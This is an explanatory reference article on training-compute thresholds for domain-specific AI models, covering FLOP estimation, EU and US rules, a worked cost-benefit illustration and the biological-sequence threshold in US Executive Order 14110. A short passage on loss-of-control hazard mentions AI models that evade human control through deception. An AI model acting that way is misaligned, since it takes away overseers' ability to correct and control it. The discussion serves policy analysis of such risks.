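# Lower or Higher Training-Compute Thresholds for Domain-Specific AI Models

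## Training-compute thresholds and domain-specific models

Some laws and proposals on artificial intelligence (AI) apply to a model only if its developer used more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold, to train it. Most compute thresholds target general-purpose models, which perform a wide range of tasks, as the large language models behind chatbots do. A few rules set a separate threshold for domain-specific models, which developers build for one field, such as protein design or weather forecasting.

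Lawmakers may lower the training-compute threshold for models in a particular field because they think the field is hazardous. For example, a fairly small biological model might help someone make a weapon. They may instead raise or waive the threshold because they think narrow science is beneficial and do not want a rule about general-purpose AI to hinder it.

### Counting the operations

A neural network consists of many numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts gradually as the network processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares training compute to the distance a car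 has travelled.

There are two standard ways to estimate it. One multiplies the operations in each training step by the number of steps. In a step the network first makes predictions (the forward pass) and then works back through its layers to find how each parameter should change (the backward pass). According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research institute that tracks AI training, the forward pass takes about two operations per connection in the network, and the backward pass takes about twice as many again. That makes six in total for each piece of data. For a typical language model, whose data comes in word fragments called tokens, the whole sum shortens to

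C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed in training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens: 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The shortcut assumes that the network uses each parameter once per token. Some architectures, including the convolutional networks common in image processing, reuse parameters at many positions, so the shortcut greatly underestimates the number of operations they perform. Anyone estimating a scientific model's compute therefore has to check its architecture before using the shortcut.

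The other method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip, and the utilisation, which is the share of that peak speed the chips actually achieve. Utilisation falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, puts it at around 30–50% for large training runs. At 40% utilisation, a thousand Nvidia A100 chips, each with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, would together perform about 1.25 × 10^17 operations per second. They would reach 10^23 FLOP in a little over nine days and 10^26 FLOP in about 25 years.

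People disagree about which compute to count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends counting only pre-training, the main training run on a large body of data. The paper notes that scaling laws (measured relations between a model's performance and its compute, size or data) describe pre-training, and that developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which makes the total tedious to keep measuring. The EU's AI Act instead counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

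Whether a threshold counts the compute used to train the original model could matter a good deal for specialised models. Suppose a small laboratory takes a language model that somebody else trained with 10^24 FLOP and fine-tunes it on protein sequences. The laboratory's model is above 10^24 FLOP from the start if the count includes the original training, but it may not come near any threshold if only the laboratory's own training counts.

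### Why regulators use it

A large part of the appeal of training-compute thresholds is that they can trigger legal duties before a model exists, whereas tests of what a model can do have to wait until it is built. Developers must reserve and pay for chips for large training runs, so they plan these runs carefully and can estimate the compute in advance.

Outsiders can also check the figure. Cloud companies already bill by chip-hours, and Heim and Koessler note that these companies can verify how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. Outsiders without such records can only make much rougher estimates. Epoch AI considers its estimates accurate to within a factor of three when developers publish the relevant details, but for GPT-4, where it relied on secondhand reports, it gives a margin of about a factor of 31 in either direction. The European Commission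 expects developers, who have the records, to get within 30%. The outside check therefore depends on a regulator's power to demand records.

Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million, at a rental price they call rather optimistic. A threshold that high does not affect universities and small firms. At the same price, however, a 10^23 FLOP run costs about $70,000, which a great many laboratories can afford, so much of this advantage disappears when a regulator lowers the threshold for a specialised field.

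Training-compute thresholds are useful only if compute is related to risk. The argument that it is related is that more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater capabilities, and greater capabilities can mean greater danger. Each of these relationships is loose, and Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They want to use thresholds as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, the results of which would determine the safeguards a developer must adopt. Their argument concerns general-purpose models, and they were uncertain whether compute thresholds make sense for biology.

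### What a threshold can trigger

The significance of a compute threshold depends on what developers must do when they exceed it. The mildest kind is a reporting threshold, which requires a developer to inform an authority but allows it to go ahead and train. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first compute thresholds of this kind, and President Trump revoked it on entering office.

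A threshold can also require a safety assessment, in which the developer tests the model for dangerous capabilities and deals with what it finds. The EU's AI Act does this for the largest general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

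Prior approval goes further, because the developer must wait for permission. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a US bill, would have required registration and benchmark tests for models trained with less compute, and a safety plan and a permit for models trained with more.

The strictest kind of compute threshold is a training cap, above which the law prohibits training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes proposed caps with limited exceptions, such as for work by a multinational safety consortium or for training runs with strong evidence of safety.

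Heim and Koessler suggest that, other things equal, stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds, so one cannot compare two thresholds by their numbers alone. Lowering a reporting threshold tenfold creates paperwork for more laboratories, while the same change to a training cap could end their research.

### What makes a model domain-specific

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Its training took very little compute by the standards of leading language models. ESM3, a different kind of protein model, learned from large numbers of biological sequences in much the way that a language model learns from text, and researchers can apply it to a variety of biological problems. Both are biological tools, meaning AI models specialised for biology. ESM3 is also a biological sequence model, meaning one trained mainly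 on DNA, RNA or protein sequences.

A weather model trained on records of past weather might use a lot of compute and still only predict how the atmosphere will develop. The European Commission gives the hypothetical example of a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which it would not treat as general-purpose.

These examples are easy to classify, but a law needs a test that also works for harder cases. The test could be based on the training data, as in the American order, which referred to models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that an authority may find it technically hard to verify how much of the data was biological, and that nobody has settled what share should bring a model within scope when the data is mixed. The test could instead be based on what the model does. That seems closer to what lawmakers care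 about, but the authority may have to wait for a finished model, losing some of the advance notice that made compute attractive.

### Stricter and more lenient treatment

The simplest way to regulate a field's AI models more strictly is to set a lower training-compute threshold for them, as the US executive order did for biological sequence models.

A regulator could also keep one compute threshold for all models and add extra duties in hazardous fields. For instance, developers of protein models and weather models might have to report at the same level of compute, but only the protein model developers would also have to submit a biosecurity assessment.

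Under direct designation, an authority decides that a particular model or class of models falls under the rules, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The European Commission already has a similar power, but only over general-purpose models. Designation can cover a dangerous small model that any workable threshold would miss, but it leaves developers less certain in advance about whether the rules apply to them.

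A more lenient option is to set a higher threshold for domain-specific models. A weather model, for example, could then use ten times as much compute as a general-purpose model before any duty began.

Under a presumption of approval, the developer still has to apply, but the authority must agree unless it can give a reason to refuse. Supervised permission keeps training above a cap prohibited by default, but the authority may let a particular project exceed the cap if the authority can monitor the work.

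Exclusion from scope is the most generous form, since the rule does not reach the class of models at all. The EU's treatment of the hypothetical weather model is an example. (The word "exemption" covers both exclusion and supervised permission, and they are worth keeping apart.)

These options also differ in what the authority learns. Under a presumption of approval or supervised permission, the authority knows about the training run and can change its decision if the project turns out to be less narrow than the developer claimed. Under an exclusion, or a higher threshold that the model stays below, it may never learn of the model, so a mistake in the definition of "domain-specific" is much harder to notice and correct.

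### The main numbers

The thresholds that matter most for specialised models lie between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. The lowest comes partly from the draft EU guidelines. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the draft suggested 10^22 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and the final version raised this to 10^23.

| Training compute | What the number marks |
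|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Early EU proposal for recognising a general-purpose model; approval level in a draft international ban on large training runs |
| 10^23 FLOP | Reporting threshold for biological sequence models in the revoked US order; current EU sign of a general-purpose model |
| 10^24 FLOP | Training cap in the draft international ban |
| 10^25 FLOP | Level at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk |
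| 10^26 FLOP | Reporting threshold for all other models in the revoked US order |

Each row stands for ten times as much compute as the row above it, so the top and bottom of the table differ by a factor of 10,000. Heim and Koessler placed the most advanced models of 2024 between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and reported that the compute used to train AI had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the leading models move down one row roughly every 20 months. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10^25 mark within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it.

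Under the American order, the developer of a protein sequence model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP would have had to report it, but the developer of a language model trained with the same compute would not. Under the EU's criterion, the protein model would ordinarily fall outside the rules that apply to that language model, because it cannot generate language, or images or video from text. Under the draft ban, the protein model would need approval unless an exemption for beneficial science applied. These treatments differ because lawmakers draw different inferences from the model's specialisation. This raises the questions of whether a model's field is good enough evidence of hazard or benefit to justify changing the threshold, and whether one set of rules can both lower it for hazardous models and raise it for beneficial ones when they may be the same models.

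## How assumed hazard and benefit set the level of a threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that thresholds centre on what regulators can measure, even where they cannot fully measure the underlying risk. Regulators can measure training compute, but that does not settle where to set the threshold. People who want a lower threshold for protein models and people who want a higher one guess differently about the same few quantities, so it helps to write these quantities down.

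### A rule with invented numbers

No law contains the following rule. It is this reference's own illustration, and all of its numbers are invented. A requirement is worth imposing on a class of models at training compute C when

e × p(C) × H > B + K.

Here p(C) is the chance that a model trained with C operations enables the harm, H is the size of the harm, and e is the share of the harm that the requirement averts. On the other side of the inequality, B is the benefit that the requirement destroys or delays, and K is the administrative cost. H, B and K must be in the same unit, such as millions of dollars, and all quantities are per model. The threshold is the lowest C at which the inequality holds.

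Only harm that would not have happened without the new model should count towards p. If an existing tool would have served an attacker just as well, the new model adds nothing to p.

Let H be 10,000, and suppose that biological models trained with 10^23 FLOP have a p of 0.1%. The expected harm is then 10 per model. A duty to report prevents a tenth of that harm (e = 0.1), or 1, and imposes a burden of 0.5, so it is worth having. A ban prevents nine tenths (e = 0.9), or 9, but its burden of 50, mostly in lost research, outweighs that benefit.

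General-purpose models trained with the same compute might have a p of only 0.001%. The table shows results for these models, for much larger general-purpose models, and for biological models if their p is a tenth of the value first assumed.

| Models | p | Harm a report averts (cost 0.5) | Harm a ban averts (cost 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, 10^23 FLOP | 0.1% | 1 (worthwhile) | 9 (not worthwhile) |
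| General-purpose, 10^23 FLOP | 0.001% | 0.01 (not worthwhile) | 0.09 (not worthwhile) |
| General-purpose, 10^26 FLOP | 1% | 10 (worthwhile) | 90 (worthwhile) |
| Biological, 10^23 FLOP, smaller p | 0.01% | 0.1 (not worthwhile) | 0.9 (not worthwhile) |

With these costs, a report is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.05%, and a ban once p exceeds about 0.56%. The assumed p for biological models is only twice the break-even level for reporting, so a special reporting threshold would no longer be justified if p were overestimated by slightly more than a factor of two.

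### Reporting early and stopping late

Lawmakers can rationally give one class of models a lower reporting threshold and a higher training cap than other models. Suppose that p for biological models only doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, reaching 0.8% at 10^26 FLOP, and that the loss from banning these models is 100 instead of 50 because a ban would delay medicines. At 10^26 FLOP, a ban would avert harm of 72, which is less than the loss it would cause, whereas a ban on general-purpose models would be worthwhile. Lawmakers who believed these numbers would require developers of biological models to report at a lower level of compute than other developers, but would allow them to train with more.

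This depends heavily on how steeply p rises. If p rose tenfold with each tenfold increase in compute, a ban on biological models would become worthwhile a little above 10^24 FLOP, even at a cost of 100. The biological cap would then have to be lower than the general one.

A more general argument also supports treating reports and bans differently. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish process regulation, which governs how developers do their work, from substantive regulation, which limits what they may do. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, which need careful cost-benefit analysis. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules such as registration, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They see the main downside as some companies doing more paperwork than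 regulators intended, which they consider practically negligible next to the risks.

That seems right for a large AI company, but it is less obvious for a three-person university laboratory with no compliance staff, the sort of developer that a low biological threshold might reach. On the other hand, the rule above undervalues reports, because it counts only the harm they avert and not what an authority learns from them about p.

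### What each direction has to assume

| Quantity | To lower the threshold for a field | To raise or waive it |
|---|---|---|
| p | Higher than for other models with the same compute, and rising with compute | Low even for large models, or slow to rise |
| H | Large enough that a small p matters | Small, or large only for harms that these models cannot cause |
| e | The requirement changes what developers or attackers can do | The requirement averts little, or other safeguards already avert the harm |
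| B and K | Small, even if many laboratories have to comply | Large, because the requirement would stop or delay valuable work |

An argument for a lower or higher threshold doesn't need every assumption in its column, since a big difference in one quantity can outweigh the others. But people often treat evidence about one quantity as evidence about another. Evidence that a model is beneficial supports a higher B, but it doesn't make p any smaller, because a model that speeds up vaccine design might also help someone design a pathogen. Benefit is also a much stronger argument against a ban than against a reporting requirement, because reporting sacrifices little of the benefit.

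Evidence of hazard is not enough to justify a lower compute threshold. If small biological models are as hazardous as large ones, p is high but does not vary with compute. Lowering the threshold would then cover more models without separating the hazardous ones from the rest, and designating particular models directly would work better.

### The trouble with estimating p

Nobody has measured p for biological models, and the nearest substitutes are forecasts about language models. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if language models had gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The increase of 1.2 percentage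 points is roughly the kind of number the rule needs, but it applies to language models collectively rather than to one model, and it is tied to capabilities rather than compute.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes a method for estimating risk from tests of what a model can do. The method combines historical cases, expert judgement and reference classes, which are sets of comparable past events whose frequency gives a starting estimate. The result still depends heavily on judgement because there have been few comparable events.

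Estimates also change with new evidence. In mid-2025, the organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial on whether access to language models helped people with laboratory work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. They also predicted that the likelihood of an outbreak would be twice as high if a repeat of the trial found that the models improved performance fivefold. In the worked example, changing p by about that much is enough to change whether biological developers should have to report.

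Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers quoted by Casper and colleagues, say that estimating the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence "is not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate the predictions. Heim and Koessler consider risk estimates the ideal basis for deciding on safeguards, but still too immature to settle the matter, because there is little historical data and assessors may miss important scenarios. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats thresholds for risk, capability and compute as having distinct functions, so that none can replace the others. On this view, the rule is useful for finding out what people disagree about, but calculating a legal threshold from it would be a mistake.

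*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) attempts a similar calculation for cyberattacks. It finds that public access to a model with some ability to carry out an intrusion from start to finish could push expected annual harm above common benchmarks for catastrophic risk. If the developer only uses the model internally, expected harm stays much closer to the acceptable range. The paper presents its numbers as a first-pass calibration and not as forecasts, but the comparison shows a weakness in writing p as a function of compute, because releasing a model can change p a lot without changing C. Setting a threshold that takes effect before training therefore requires an assumption about what the developer will do afterwards.

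### Catastrophe and precaution

The rule treats a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 10. Many people would disagree if the loss were an epidemic, because society could not undo it. One way to account for this is to give catastrophic harm extra weight. If H is multiplied by ten, the report that was not worthwhile at the smaller biological p becomes worthwhile again, because it now averts a weighted harm of 1 at a cost of 0.5.

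The same adjustment also affects the ban. At the original p of 0.1%, a ban on biological models at 10^23 FLOP would now avert harm of 90 at a cost of 50. Someone who defends a low reporting threshold on precautionary grounds therefore has to explain why precaution does not also support a low cap. One possible answer is that a ban could itself contribute to a catastrophe if it prevents research that would have helped stop a natural pandemic.

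Another answer is that some precautions are easier to reverse. Heim and Koessler accept that a compute threshold may trigger precautionary safeguards, provided that developers can drop them once they show that the model is safe enough. This works for security measures around a finished model, but less well for a cap on training compute, because developers can't test a model they weren't allowed to train.

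### Two hazards, two probabilities

A single p also combines different harms. Misuse hazard is harm that people use a model to cause, for example with a biological weapon. Loss-of-control hazard is harm from an AI system that acts against human interests and that nobody can stop. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that the revoked American order named both hazards, mentioning models that make it easier for non-experts to produce weapons and models that evade human control through deception.

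The two chances can be very different for the same model. A protein model might help a person make a weapon and still have no ability to deceive anyone or act by itself. A large general-purpose model might raise both concerns. A better version of the rule would add the two harms separately:

e₁ × p₁(C) × H₁ + e₂ × p₂(C) × H₂ > B + K,

where the first set of terms is for misuse and the second for loss of control. The requirement's effectiveness differs between them as well. A biosecurity assessment may avert some misuse while doing nothing about loss of control.

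This separation explains much of the appeal of exempting narrow science from a training cap. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, would still permit some training runs under a regime of restraint, including those "aimed at narrow, safe domains". Narrowness and safety are separate conditions, though. Narrowness is a good reason to expect a small p₂, but it is not much evidence about p₁, and the paper's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any model that can directly cause large-scale harm.

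### Two tests for a field's own threshold

Heim and Koessler propose two considerations for deciding whether a field should have its own compute threshold. The key one is whether scaling laws apply in the field, so that risk rises with compute there too. In the rule, this means that p has to rise with C.

A scaling law is not quite enough to set the level of a threshold, because a model could become better at predicting protein sequences without becoming more useful to an attacker. Cohere, an AI developer that such rules might affect, makes a similar objection about AI in general in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, prefers thresholds based on what a model enables people to do. These would track hazard more closely but would lose the advance notice that compute gives.

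The number of actors in scope also matters. If the necessary compute is available to a broad range of people, Heim and Koessler think a threshold for the field may not be practicable. The rule as written does not account for this problem, because under it the harm averted and the costs both grow in proportion to the number of models. But an authority has limited staff, and if it receives more reports than it can read, each one averts less harm. In the worked example, if e fell from 0.1 to 0.04, the harm averted by a biological report would fall to 0.4, which is less than the report's cost.

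Both tests leave Heim and Koessler uncertain about thresholds for biological models. For highly specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2, they find little established research on scaling laws, and they think data quality matters much more than it does for general-purpose models. These tools also need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would apply to many laboratories. They are somewhat more open to thresholds for models like ESM3, although research on how these models scale was similarly scarce when they wrote in 2024.

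If a field passes both tests, the regulator still has to choose a level. Heim and Koessler compare three positions for general-purpose models. A threshold above the largest existing models focuses on the few models whose abilities are hardest to predict, but may miss risky models that already exist. A threshold at the level of the largest models also covers existing models that may already show warning signs. A threshold below that level leaves a margin of safety, but is the most likely to burden developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

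How strict a threshold is for a specialised field depends on how much compute the largest models in that field used. If the largest protein models used 10^24 FLOP, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be lenient for protein models. The same threshold would be strict for language models, the largest of which have now probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

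The regulator must also allow for improvements made after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They suggest that regulators could add a safety buffer of about a factor of ten for improvements that developers have not yet discovered. A regulator who thinks models become hazardous at 10^24 FLOP might therefore set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP.

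### Why algorithmic progress pulls both ways

Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although better data contributes too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes an access effect, where more actors can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, where each actor gets better performance from the same investment.

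Heim and Koessler point out that as training becomes more efficient, regulators have reasons both to lower a threshold and to raise it. If models trained with 10^22 FLOP next year can do what models trained with 10^23 FLOP do today, regulators would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models with the same capabilities. But many more laboratories can afford 10^22 FLOP. Lowering the threshold would bring startups and academics into scope and increase the cost of oversight, which is a reason to raise it instead.

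The size of the problem depends on the speed of progress, which is very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP meant to track a fixed capability would have to fall to 10^23 in three years. The same drop would take about ten years at the low end of his interval and less than two at the high end.

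Other estimates do little to narrow the range:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a figure of two- to sixfold a year, from a 2024 study.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds reductions between twofold and 400-fold a year when it compares models directly. The median is about tenfold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from a research institute concerned with catastrophic AI risk, arrives at its headline figure by giving subjective weights to trends at different levels of capability.

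Researchers also disagree about what these figures measure. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes only a 7.5-fold gain over its whole study period to improvements that developers shared. It also finds that one developer can need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability. At that extreme, one developer could reach a hazardous capability with 10^24 FLOP while another needed 6 × 10^25, so any single threshold would catch their models at different levels of hazard.

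*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured efficiency gain comes from a few innovations that help more as training runs grow. Its experiments compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older type of neural network. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds for larger runs, a threshold of 10^23 FLOP may need to fall more slowly than one of 10^26. However, the paper extrapolates from experiments with at most 10^18 FLOP, so Ho is cautious about relying on it.

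These estimates all concern language models, so they are weak evidence about how quickly a threshold for protein models should move. Data may widen the difference between the two kinds of model. If data quality matters as much for biological tools as Heim and Koessler think, a better dataset could raise p considerably, and perhaps suddenly, without any change in compute.

Even for general-purpose models, Heim and Koessler think a threshold meant to track the same risk should fall no faster than algorithms improve. This is because a given capability may become less dangerous over time, if society gets better at defending itself or fewer people are willing and able to misuse a model. They also expect a threshold chosen out of precaution to rise as regulators learn which models are harmless.

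Cheaper chips also give regulators a reason to raise thresholds. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Lower prices let more people train a model with 10^23 FLOP without making that model any more hazardous. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that regulators might raise a threshold to keep the number of regulated developers manageable, and note that this would mean accepting more risk.

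The number of models a threshold covers may grow quickly even if the threshold stays the same. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10^26. It suggests that authorities could lighten the duties on less risky models or exclude some models altogether. Regulators therefore have a reason to exempt harmless scientific models apart from their benefits, since each exemption frees staff for other work.

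A threshold could instead adjust automatically. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the most compute used for any model so far. This would keep the rule focused on the leading developers, but the threshold would rise with the compute they use, which has been growing about fivefold a year for leading language models. If that growth continues while the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, then after two years the automatic threshold would be about 2,500 times higher than one that tracked the capability. Regulators can keep either the regulated capability or the number of regulated developers roughly constant, but probably not both.

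*The Closing Window* says that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were eventually enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Specialised biological tools start much closer to that point than general-purpose models because they need much less compute.

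## The lower US reporting threshold for biological sequence models

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a reporting threshold for biological sequence models that was a thousand times lower than the general one. It remained US policy for less than fifteen months.

### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2(a) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or had shown that they intended to. The order defines such a model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in a wide range of contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

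Companies had to tell the federal government, on an ongoing basis, about:

- current and planned training, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the parameter values that training produces), and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company did in response.

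The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on a few named topics. One was whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. The others, such as self-replication and finding software vulnerabilities, have little to do with a protein model.

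The order's legal authority was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president prepare American industry to support national defence. Among other powers, the act lets the government demand reports and inspect records to study what industry can supply, and the order used the act only to collect information.

Section 4.2(b) of the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to define and regularly update the technical conditions that would trigger a report. The Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, but no health or science-funding agency. Until Commerce defined its own conditions, the section required reports for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and for any model trained "using primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10^23. Commerce could therefore have changed the biological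 threshold without a new order or an act of Congress.

A separate reporting duty covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations, but less than 17 minutes to reach 10^23. The thousand A100 chips in the earlier example, which could pass the biological threshold in about nine days, have about 0.3% of that capacity. The cluster reports would therefore have given the government a second source of information about the largest general-purpose training runs, but very little about biological ones.

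The two halves of section 4.2 are also not fully consistent. A protein model is not trained on broad data in the ordinary sense, and it can pass 10^23 operations with fewer than "tens of billions" of parameters. Read strictly, the definition would exclude many of the models that the lower threshold seems intended to cover. But section 4.2(b) applies the reporting duty to "any model" above the thresholds, so the more natural reading is that the thresholds alone were to determine which models it covered until Commerce replaced them.

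### The missing reason

Neither the order's opening statement of purpose and principles nor section 4.2 explains why the threshold for biological models is 1,000 times lower. The closest thing to a reason is a policy passage that lists biotechnology first among the areas where AI poses pressing security risks, which explains the government's concern about biology but not its choice of 10^23. When the Commerce Department returned to the biological threshold in 2024, it cited the order and added no explanation.

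CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, inferred from the order's many biosecurity provisions that the White House considered biological risk a major concern for AI safety. It noted that the lower threshold would put biological models under more oversight than general-purpose ones. It also described how people might misuse biological design tools, which predict or design biological molecules, to create pathogens or toxins or to evade screening. This is a plausible explanation for the lower threshold, but it comes from CSET, not the government.

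Another possible explanation is that the government set each threshold near the top of the range of training compute used in its field. Commerce wrote in 2024 that 10^26 exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and a survey published in January 2024 found only one biological sequence model above 10^23. If so, the gap between the thresholds mostly reflects how much less compute biological models used, not an official judgement that biological training is a thousand times as dangerous. Both explanations could be true, since a government with no particular worry about biology would have had no reason to set a separate threshold for it.

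The order also commissioned research that might have justified a specific threshold. According to CSET, it called for the Department of Homeland Security to identify which types of AI model posed the greatest chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for a National Academies study of generative models trained on biological data. The government set the reporting threshold before it had the results, which Casper and colleagues would accept for a duty to report.

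### Which models the threshold covered

The January 2024 survey was Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Epoch AI researchers collected nearly a hundred models from the scientific literature, published surveys, benchmark leaderboards, popular downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and past entries to a protein structure prediction contest. For each model, they recorded the training data, the intended task and whether the developer had released the weights. Their chart of training compute covers 46 systems from 2018 to 2023.

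The only model in Epoch AI's dataset above the threshold was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model with 100 billion parameters. Its training used about a trillion tokens and about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the threshold. Researchers at Tsinghua University and BioMap Research, a biotechnology company based in China, trained it on 768 A100 chips in the first half of 2023. A US reporting requirement would not ordinarily apply to these developers.

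But more than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the threshold, and Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train biological sequence models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years. This estimate depends on which models it includes. A single exponential curve fitted the whole dataset poorly, so the researchers left out the smallest training runs of each year. They had no principled way to choose a cutoff, so they tried dropping the bottom 20%, 30% and 40%, which gave annual growth rates ranging from 8.7-fold to 10.4-fold.

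At ninefold annual growth, a developer that trained a model with 10^22 FLOP would pass 10^23 about a year later. If the trend had continued, the threshold would have gone from covering one model to covering the next models from perhaps a dozen laboratories within roughly the order's lifetime. The same growth would take the field from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP in a little over three years.

Limited data might slow this down. Epoch AI estimated that public databases held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences, or roughly 1.4 trillion tokens, counting each amino acid as one token. Training a model with 12 billion parameters once on each of those tokens would use about 10^23 FLOP. To go far beyond the threshold, a developer would need a larger model, repeated passes over the same proteins, or other data such as DNA. The databases were growing much more slowly than compute. Over the year to 2023,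 GenBank, a large DNA database, grew by 31%, and the main archive of experimentally determined protein structures grew by 6.5%.

### The word "primarily"

The order defines "omics" and "synthetic biology", but it does not define "biological sequence data" or say how much of it makes a model "primarily" biological. Epoch AI considered this a potential gap under at least one interpretation of the order. If "primarily" means more than half, a developer could train a model on a lot of biological data without having to report the model, as long as it used more data of other kinds.

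The survey gives the real example of Galactica-120B, a language model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, partly on protein and gene databases. Most of its data was text, so the biological threshold probably didn't apply to it, and its training compute was far below the general threshold.

The gap could extend to larger models. Epoch AI notes that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the biological threshold, typically learns from around ten trillion tokens. Even if its developer included every known protein sequence, these would make up only about an eighth of the data, so the developer would not have had to report the model. Epoch AI thinks such models might match or exceed the abilities of smaller, purely biological ones.

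A language model that a laboratory fine-tunes on proteins with 10^22 FLOP could fall outside the biological threshold whether or not the government counts the original training. If the government counts it, nearly all the data is text, so the model was not trained primarily on biological sequences. If the government counts only the fine-tuning, the compute is a tenth of the threshold.

Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI, illustrates the difficulty with two models in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, submitted to the Commerce Department. Biological data makes up 60% of the first model's training data and 40% of the second's, but the second has twice as much data in total. For every 60 units of biological data the first model is trained on, the second is trained on 80, yet only the first would count as biological under a majority test.

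Encode Justice proposed setting either a percentage or a fixed quantity of biological data, and admitted that both were imperfect. A percentage still misses large models trained on mixed data and may burden small models trained only on biological data. A fixed quantity avoids both problems, but progress in model design could quickly make it obsolete. A quantity test seems to suit the rule's purpose better, because adding text to a training set does not remove what a model has learned from protein data. It would also cover some general-purpose models whose training data happened to include a protein database, but their developers are often large companies that could handle the paperwork.

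### The Commerce Department's proposal and the revocation

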